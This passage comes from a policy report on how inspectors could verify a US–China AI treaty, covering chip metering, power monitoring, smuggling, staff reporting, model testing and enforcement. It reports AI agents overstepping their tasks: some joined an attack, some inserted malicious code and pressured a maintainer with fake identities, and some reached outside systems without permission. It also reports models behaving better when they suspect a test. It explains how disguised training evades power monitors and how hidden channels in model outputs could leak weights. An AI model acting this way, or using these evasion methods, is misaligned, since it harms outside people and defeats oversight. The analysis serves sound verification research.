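The 0.51 is the least energy a hidden 8-bit operation can use, in picojoules, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws. The 2 is there because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. So in the worst case, meter readings cannot rule out that the chip did more hidden operations than it could have done in the declared format if it had done nothing else.

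This overstates the danger somewhat, because hidden arithmetic on zeros is useless to someone cheating. But in a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. If inspectors re-ran the declared work and also knew the chip's clock speed, the worst case would fall from 1.16 to 0.34, but no method of establishing the clock speed is ready to deploy. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power, the figure falls to 0.059.

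Power data are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. During training, the chip periodically updates the model's parameters, and its power draw dips briefly each time. Inference, which means running a finished model, has no such step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its own training data.

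They then disguised training in four ways. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. It caught only 48–88% of recordings for the fourth, in which the operator trained a small add-on to the model in short bursts between long stretches of inference. An extra rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so the slowest disguise would stretch a 96-day run to more than 300 days.

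Chips also report their own power, temperature and clock speed, so using these readings would avoid the need to fit a probe to each chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used them to detect training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, though detection fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. The larger problem is that the operator controls the software that collects the readings, and could replay old readings in place of current ones.

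Cheating can also be detected without examples of it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. The alarm threshold was based on 340 five-second stretches of such work. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to them, one type of hidden training became undetectable, and no alarm revealed the failure. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a reference warhead, where the hard part is showing that the reference is genuine. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training that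 closely resembles the kind they want to detect.

Nobody knows how well these results carry over to a large data centre, since Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson each worked with a single chip. False alarms could be a serious problem. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips set off alarms together, which would probably happen during a large training run. They might not be able to distinguish a run on 300 chips from the false alarms.

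#### Limiting what the chips can do

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but they need to exchange very little to produce a chatbot's answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups (of 128, for example) with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would require only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

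A single group of 128 chips would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the limit would work well at that threshold. But the same group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 226 days. The method would also be less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

If governments trust none of these methods, they can switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because it gives up all the economic benefits of running AI on those chips.

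### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites are most useful for finding large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the few smaller ones. A 10 MW site needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres, whereas a 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

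Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Investigators looking for a 30 MW load would have a manageable list of sites to check, but a 0.3 MW load is typical of mid-sized commercial customers, of which there are millions. Utilities would have no record of a site that generated its own power.

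These methods assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide, outsiders cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Hiding the 30,000-chip run would therefore be difficult but not impossible. Their conclusion relies on open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Investigators could also look for hidden sites by working out which chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips untraced. That would be enough for 33 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 3,000 of 10²⁴.

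### Protecting secrets during inspections

The methods that need the least access are often the ones that reveal least about what a chip is doing.

| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | What the inspected country must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Nothing |
| Chip register and factory records | Could start within about a year | Disclosure of owners, sites and production |
| Inspections, cameras and seals | Technically possible now | Foreign inspectors inside data centres |
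| Location by signal delay | Feasible soon, but keys may be insecure | Signed replies from each chip |
| Metering and off-switches inside chips | In research | Chips and software that both governments have examined |
| Power sensors | Tested on single chips | A probe on the power cables and supervised recordings |
| Limits on connections between chips | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment | Rewired data centres and regular checks |
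| Network taps | Designed but not built | A device on every data line, and storage of the traffic |
| Re-running declared work | Needs a cluster that both governments trust | Code, data and models sent to that cluster |

Governments have dealt with a similar problem under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. A member state can request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member state, including a private chemical plant or a military base. Under the rules on "managed access", the host may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals, and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is not a violation.

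Many of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection methods would suit a data centre. The host could cover screens and let inspectors choose racks at random and read the serial numbers. But inspectors couldn't tell by looking at a rack whether its chips were training a model or answering customers, whereas a chemical sample can show that a banned substance is present. Governments can also be reluctant to use their inspection powers. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

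*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a network tap that would give inspectors evidence without showing them the data. The tap sits on every line into and out of a data centre and computes hashes of the traffic. Inspectors receive only these hashes, which are short codes that identify the data without revealing them. They can later pick some hashes and demand the matching data, which the operator sends to a secure facility that re-runs the work and checks whether it was allowed. If the operator alters the data, the hash no longer matches.

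Neither government would have to trust the other's electronics, because passive splitters would copy the light in the optical fibres. Each could then see what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere.

The tap would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not stop the training itself. But the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and an operator could hide a message in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They expect software that makes answers exactly repeatable to prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has already published some such software.

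### What smuggling means for the opening inventory

A chip register depends on an accurate initial list, and China's would be hard to check. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with the company's chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, took part in the smuggling, but some attempts to inspect Megaspeed's shipments had failed. If Nvidia can't say where its chips went, a treaty inspectorate would start with even less information.

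The estimates are therefore imprecise. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 had the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

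Suppose China declared 300,000 smuggled chips, roughly the number for which Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations. If the true figure were 660,000, the 360,000 undeclared chips would be enough for 12 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could not tell from the estimates alone whether the declaration was honest.

Trade records can narrow the range. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify other routes, including purchases by universities. These checks are valuable because the people who kept the records were not preparing them for treaty inspectors. The checks would be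 less useful once smugglers knew that inspectors were comparing the records.

Researchers have also estimated China's total computing power. One ChinaTalk writer added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and foreign cloud access, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, another writer, who didn't know the first result, estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, though the second writer admits that both estimates could be wrong. Even the difference between them, 100,000 H100-equivalents, is more than three times what the 10²⁶ run needs.

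Chinese companies get some of their computing power from chips outside China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models, but such traces would not show whether the chips were in China or abroad. A register should therefore record who uses each chip as well as where it is, and countries that host rented chips would have to take part.

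Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them, because a declaration could expose their suppliers to American prosecutors. The parties could reduce this fear by agreeing not to use declarations made before a fixed date as evidence in criminal cases or as grounds for seizing the chips. China would probably want assurances in return, since the United States has no complete public register of its own chips either.

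Hidden chips would matter somewhat less over time. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued and inspectors registered every new chip, chips made before the treaty began would make up only about 16% of the world's computing power two years later. But until they wore out, 660,000 hidden chips could still carry out 22 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

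## Checking research and model behaviour

Inspectors cannot detect a new training method by counting chips. The method may fit in a few pages of code, and researchers can test it on a small model first. At the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP used 0.3% of the capacity available over 96 days. An experiment of 10²² FLOP would use 0.003%, far too little for inspectors to account for. If the experiment produced a more efficient method, the laboratory's next declared run could yield a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

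Chips do the same arithmetic whether a person or an AI system chose the experiment, so hardware checks reveal little about automated research. They also don't show how an already trained model behaves. Baker and colleagues limited their study of verification to work that uses thousands of chips for months. For smaller projects, inspectors depend mostly on people who know what a laboratory is doing, tests of its models and incident reports.

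### Staff, inspectors and intelligence agencies

Large projects are hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, using lists from the models' developers. These lists probably leave out many others, such as data centre staff and suppliers.

If *n* people know about a breach and each has a chance *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, the same formula as for missing chips.

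| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |

The percentages for each person are invented, and the formula assumes that people decide independently. But colleagues who are loyal or frightened for the same reason will tend to stay silent together, and many contributors see only their own part of a project. A treaty can try to raise *p*, the chance that each person talks, by protecting those who do. A government that wants to cheat can reduce *n*, the number of people involved, by using a small, carefully vetted team.

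#### Whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer has made to inspectors, since people can't contradict a claim they have never seen. They also suggest anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. If everyone has to attend, going to a meeting doesn't identify anyone as an informant. Whistleblowers could expose an undeclared project, a doctored incident report or a new model doing research before its nine months are up, but they can't report a danger that nobody has noticed.

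Letting employees report to foreign inspectors is the harder problem. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects employees who confidentially report a suspected crime to an American official or a lawyer, but it does not mention foreign inspectors. China broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data that bear on national security, so a Chinese engineer who spoke to an American inspector would take a serious risk. Both countries would need a legal exception for treaty inspectors.

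Even with identical exceptions, the Chinese engineer would have less reason to rely on the courts, because they answer to the same leadership that might be breaking the treaty. Whistleblowing could therefore work fairly well in the United States but probably not very well in China. This would complicate negotiation as well as inspection, because the United States would be agreeing to a check that would mainly reveal any American violations.

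#### Interviews

Interviews can catch people even when they don't want to reveal anything. Inspectors would question staff separately on a short list of agreed topics and compare their answers. They could ask who chose an experiment, which model wrote the code and when that model finished training. Someone who hadn't really supervised the work might struggle to answer, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

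Staff can rehearse a false story, though, and a small group can rehearse it well. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would help, but they advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. The interviews would also have to be private, because staff would be less candid with a company lawyer present in an American interview or a security official in a Chinese one.

#### Resident inspectors

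A resident inspector would work inside the laboratory. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) contains the closest existing idea, calling for outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise during development, as in July. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An inspector with access to records could check both, as well as whether a model was doing research too soon.

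Experience with Anthropic suggests that evaluators' level of access matters. METR's September observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR 2026) relied on information from the company and access through an API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It refers readers who want a broader view to its later assessment of automated research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

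Employee-level access would also be useful for spying, so neither government is likely to give it to the other's inspectors. As a compromise, each country could place its own evaluators in its laboratories and let the other country's inspectors question them and sample their records. As further safeguards, Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors so that only brief results get out, or using AI auditors whose memory the parties can wipe afterwards.

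China might find it easier than the United States to install domestic inspectors. Sheehan describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing of models, while American arrangements depend heavily on the companies' consent. CNAS (2025) warned that voluntary information-sharing between American laboratories and their government already faced hurdles and would probably be insufficient as the laboratories had more to lose by being open. But China's regulators are part of the government under inspection, so Washington would have little reason to trust them.

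#### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission to look for a secret laboratory or for messages ordering staff to hide a project. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. In an AI treaty, smaller members could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

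The evidence may be hard to use, because publishing it could expose an informant or a method, and the accused state can call it a fabrication. An agency that breaks into a laboratory to look for a forbidden algorithm can also copy it, whereas photographing a missile by satellite doesn't give anyone the missile. The target can't tell whether the agency was checking compliance or stealing the algorithm.

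#### When fewer people are involved

Automated research weakens all of these methods because fewer people know what is going on. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including managers, data centre workers and those overseeing the AI. They also raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said in 2024 that, with a few years of research, developers could probably make the systems that existed then refuse to violate agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with later systems.

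Many of the July agents joined the attack after noting that it was outside their task, which is a reason for caution. A treaty meant to guard against AI systems escaping oversight should not depend on those systems to report an escape.

### Testing each other's models

Two rival countries are unlikely to accept each other's test results without checking them, or to give each other full access to their models. As a compromise, they could agree on a common set of tests, which each country's institute would run with observers from the other country present. The observers could also add some tests at short notice.

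Allies have begun to cooperate on testing. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Sharing methods is a much smaller step than mutual recognition, in which each country would accept the other's assessment of a model.

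Sheehan thinks the United States and China could share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as deliberately evading human control. But knowing how to test for an ability is sometimes close to knowing how to build it. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan favours techniques that add much more safety than capability, for example one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. A government would probably want even its adversaries to adopt such a technique.

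Testers can also cause an incident. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in its cyber tests had acted against real people and systems. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design before resuming most of the work. A joint American–Chinese test centre would need at least the same precautions, because one country could mistake an accident there for an attack.

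#### Which version to test

METR made its observations on 23 September, using an early version of Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. A company can change a model a lot in seven weeks, so tests are needed at several points in development. They also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, such as July's prototype.

To learn what a model can do, inspectors should test the version with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A hacking test on Fable would partly measure those safeguards.

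They also need to know that the model they are examining is the one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running it in a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides sensitive data from both. This could confirm that the model's weights and code match those in deployment. But existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined state. A model with the same weights can also behave differently if someone gives it new tools or runs thousands of copies together.

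#### What access to give

Testers who can only send a model questions see its answers but may not see how it reached them. For Mythos 5.2, METR also had a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Letting the company edit the summary may be reasonable in a voluntary arrangement, but a treaty should let a company remove only trade secrets and should require that the other party be told when something has been removed.

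### Models that recognise a test

The main weakness of model testing is that models often detect when they are being tested and may then behave better than they would in real use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic said that the model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

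Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that this awareness had affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by the user cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic found a link between awareness of a test and a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The 43% is consistent with AISI's 96%, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion.

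Neither figure shows how much worse the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Some of the changes may be harmless, and Anthropic encourages its models to act the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A treaty could require developers to compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

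A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a model would resist human control. A safe model passes their test 95% of the time, and an unsafe model passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is:

0.2*q* ÷ (0.2*q* + 0.8 × 0.95)

If unsafe models rarely recognise the test and *q* is 10%, a pass reduces the inspectors' estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to 2.6%. If unsafe models usually recognise the test and *q* is 90%, the estimate falls only to 19%, so the inspectors learn almost nothing from a pass. A failure is still evidence that the model is unsafe, because a model that suspects a test has a strong incentive to behave well.

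An alternative is to monitor models in everyday use, usually by having a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning. This is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

### Incident reports as a form of verification

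A duty to report incidents helps with verification because others often have evidence that can confirm or contradict the report. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, compares three sets of incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, five days before its joint statement with OpenAI, and later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own records. It would have had that evidence even if OpenAI had denied everything.

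Some incidents have no such witness. After the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had reached the systems of outside organisations without permission. Before the search, the company could have reported in good faith that nothing had happened. A treaty should therefore require developers to search their logs regularly as well as report what they happen to notice.

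Comparing independent lists of incidents gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, while victims, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies find 10, and five are on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that others found, so they may have reported about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 40, with 15 on neither list. The real total would probably be higher, because developers are most likely to report the incidents that victims already know about.

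The reports also have to be comparable. IST found that the level of detail varied, with AISI's disclosure the most complete, and asked what a standard form should look like. It also wanted the exact instructions given to the agents, which would help to distinguish behaviour that came from the model itself from behaviour caused by badly written instructions. All the incidents IST examined involved disabled safety classifiers, no real-time monitoring and some route to the internet, so a standard form should cover each of these.

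Governments will hide incidents if reporting one counts as admitting a breach. The treaty should instead treat a late or false report as the breach, and an honest report as compliance.

### Warning signs of a loss of control

IST has also proposed a way to decide which signs deserve attention. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts the "indications and warning" systems that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Its seven *indicators* are behaviours to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that one of them has happened.

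| Indicator | What it means | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning; invented explanations |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people, or working with other AI systems, to get around controls | Attempts to obtain extra access through staff or other agents |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
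| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Old behaviour returning after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, tools or human help beyond what people allowed | Unusual network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal | Good results in training but harmful ones in new situations |
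| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour | Unlogged changes to the model or its parameters |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest to verify because it can be seen directly in network and permission logs. Scheming is much harder to verify because two experts could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was hiding something or was confused.

The method also has a scale from Level 0, with no indications anywhere, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrections no longer work. Level 1 covers indications seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments, and Level 4 covers widespread incidents with measurable harm.

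In August, IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. But the scale also lists two or more indicators in the same system as a sign of Level 3, and IST found three in the malicious code case. There is a case for Level 2 because the agents were taking part in tests, but two governments with a duty to act at Level 3 would have ample grounds to disagree about which level applied. They would need to settle the dispute quickly, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 such systems may already be in use on a large scale.

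The method does not include a way to send these warnings to another government. Kelly and colleagues presented it on their April visit to China, so some Chinese experts at least know about it. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular talks to develop shared definitions and exchange information on incidents, and *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary notification channel.

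Under a treaty, a developer that finds a suspicious pattern in its logs might report it to its national institute. The institute would identify the indicator, assign a level and, at Level 2 or above, have to notify its counterpart within a fixed time. The notice would include enough evidence for the counterpart to question the rating, and enough technical detail to look for the same behaviour in its own country's models. The weak point is the national institute, whose government may prefer not to send the notice, so evidence from victims and other sources is still necessary.

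### Which duties inspectors could check

| How well | Duty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Report incidents that affect outsiders | Victims have their own evidence |
| Well | Show that operators can cut a data centre's power and network connections | Inspectors can watch a drill |
| Well | Run agreed tests on declared models | Observers can attend |
| Partly | Keep new models out of AI research for nine months | Resident inspectors can check records, but only at declared laboratories |
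| Partly | Have people explain AI-generated research before using it | Auditors can question staff, but staff may not understand the model itself |
| Partly | Monitor agents inside the company and report internal incidents | Inspectors depend on complete and honest logs |
| Hardly at all | Avoid forbidden work on algorithms | A few people can do it with little equipment |
| Hardly at all | Ensure that a model has no tendency to resist control | The model may recognise the test |

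These ratings assume that both governments admit inspectors. In China, the "partly" duties would probably be harder to check, because whistleblowers would take greater risks and domestic inspectors would have less independence. The treaty could sensibly make the duties in the first group binding from the start and add those in the second once resident inspectors are in place. A ban on algorithm research, which MIRI considers essential to keeping a compute limit effective, would depend almost entirely on intelligence agencies.

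## Responding to breaches, withdrawal and new technology

Some duties in an AI treaty would be very hard for inspectors to check, and opponents of a treaty base their case on this. Shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advised the American government to talk but sign nothing. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports regular talks, voluntary norms and a crisis hotline. It opposes enforceable limits, arguing that they restrain only the party that complies when cheating is hard to detect.

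### Two treaties that failed

The institute's first case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. They planned their navies around these limits for about a decade. Then Japan left the treaty and built as it liked, while the others' navies were still organised around the limits.

Japan's exit was slower than this suggests. The treaty required two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936. The US Navy began building its first new battleship, the *North Carolina*, in October 1937, about a week before Japan began the *Yamato*. The American ship was much smaller because its designers had kept to the old limit of 35,000 tons, which supports the institute's argument. But Congress had also held the American fleet back, because until 1934 it did not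 authorise all the ships that the naval treaties allowed. A race without limits would not obviously have suited Japan either. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, accepted a smaller fleet because Japan could not afford to outbuild the United States.

In the second case, the violator stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Western governments had grounds for suspicion for a decade but no way to settle the matter, so R Street Institute isn't quite right that the honest parties never saw this coming. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The next year the US government publicly raised the possibility of a breach, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention has no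 inspectors, and complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Much stronger evidence came only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

The institute sees no equivalent of naval tonnage in AI. For research on algorithms that seems correct, and the biological case is a good comparison, since a small team can do the work in an ordinary-looking building. For large training runs it is overstated, because inspectors can count chips. (Tonnage wasn't so easy to see either. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded their permitted weight for years.)

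AI is a harder case than the institute's examples in two ways, though. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required the United States to give up little, whereas an AI treaty would require it to give up part of a lead it values highly. The *Yamato* also took four years to build, while 30,000 chips can finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days. A treaty can survive some cheating, but only if cheaters can expect to lose more than they gain and the other parties can react before the cheating is complete.

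### Making cheating a bad bet

In the first section's example of a modest danger, a state that races while its rival holds back gains 8 points. Suppose now that the rival may catch it. If that happens in time, the cheat gains nothing and suffers a penalty of *P* points. With a probability of detection *p*, cheating loses on average when:

*p* × *P* > (1 − *p*) × 8, or *p* > 8 ÷ (8 + *P*)

This assumes that detection ends the project. If the cheat has already finished its model and keeps it, it has the 8 points whether or not it is caught, and *p* must be greater than 8 ÷ *P*.

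| Penalty | Detection needed if the cheat is stopped in time | Detection needed if the cheat keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 50% | Even 100% only breaks even |
| 24 points | 25% | 33% |
| 72 points | 10% | 11% |

A large penalty can therefore make up for weak inspections, but only if governments would impose it. If they would impose the 24-point penalty only half the time, it deters no better than a 12-point one, and the chance of detection needed in the middle column rises from 25% to 40%. Large penalties also do more harm to states that are wrongly accused. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 5% of the time, that state loses an average of 1.2 points under a 24-point penalty, which gives it a reason not to join.

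When the danger seems severe, a state that races against a restrained rival already gets a payoff of −5, so the treaty needs no penalty to deter racing.

Between two powers of similar strength, the most believable penalty is probably that the other side starts racing again. In the modest-danger example, each then gets −5 in every round. Let *k* be the number of rounds before the rival notices, and let a state value each round at a fraction *δ* of the one before. Cheating brings 8 points a round for *k* rounds and −5 from then on, which adds up to:

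(8 − 13*δᵏ*) ÷ (1 − *δ*)

Complying has a payoff of zero, so it is better than cheating whenever *δᵏ* is greater than 8/13, or about 0.62. If a round lasts three months and the rival notices cheating after one round, *δ* only has to exceed 0.62. If the rival takes a year, or four rounds, *δ* has to exceed 0.89, so a much more patient government would still cheat. The threat of a renewed race fails altogether if cheating produces a permanent lead, because there are no later rounds in which to punish it. People who expect superintelligence soon have good reason to doubt that the threat would be enough to deter cheating.

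### Reacting in time

Breakout time is the time a party would need, after starting to cheat, to gain the forbidden capability. The other parties can prevent a breach from succeeding only if:

detection time + response time < breakout time

In this example, a government orders a registered data centre with 30,000 chips to begin a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The deadlines for an explanation and for inspectors' access in the timetable below come from MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The other figures are guesses.

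| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Monitors notice that the chips are training a large model | 7 |
| The accused government explains itself | 5 |
| The other parties decide that they don't believe the explanation | 14 |
| Inspectors gain access | 1 |
| Pressure from the other parties stops the run | 14 |
| **Total** | **41** |

The training run needs 96 days, so enforcement under the treaty would stop it 55 days before it finished. The violator would still have a partly trained model that had used about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors would have to secure the saved copies of the model as well as stop the chips.

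At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run takes 29 days, and the other parties are 12 days too late, even though they notice it just as quickly.

The easiest remedy is to make the operator switch the chips off while the parties argue. MIRI's draft requires this whenever inspectors can't adequately verify how a site is using its chips. If the chips were switched off a day after the alarm, the whole process would take eight days instead of 41. However, a false alarm would also shut down an honest company's data centre, and a government that has decided to break the treaty openly may ignore the order.

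The parties could also lengthen the breakout time. Article VI of the draft lets them cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, so that nobody builds up a large reserve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting chips exist at all may leave too little warning. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose not to propose this because people would lose the use of existing AI.

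None of this helps with an undiscovered site, since it could go undetected indefinitely. For such sites, the treaty depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty.

### What the other parties can do

An apparent breach may be a mistake, so the first step under most treaties is to ask the accused government for an explanation. Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, the government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and give its explanation within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI.

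If the explanation fails, the complaining party can ask for an inspection on demand. Once the Executive Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the building and search any people or vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the complaining party must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The searches would probably stop anyone from driving away with a rack of chips, but they would not prevent the deletion of logs or the transfer of a model's weights, which can take much less than a day.

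The next step is to take away benefits. The Council can order extra monitoring, restrict a member's AI work or make it give up hardware. MIRI says members would gain access to the coalition's supervised chips, chipmaking equipment and markets for AI services, while outsiders would lose it. These are strong incentives for a country that buys its chips abroad, but weaker ones for the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. They may also be weaker for China, because American export controls already deny it some of these benefits, so the Council could not suspend them.

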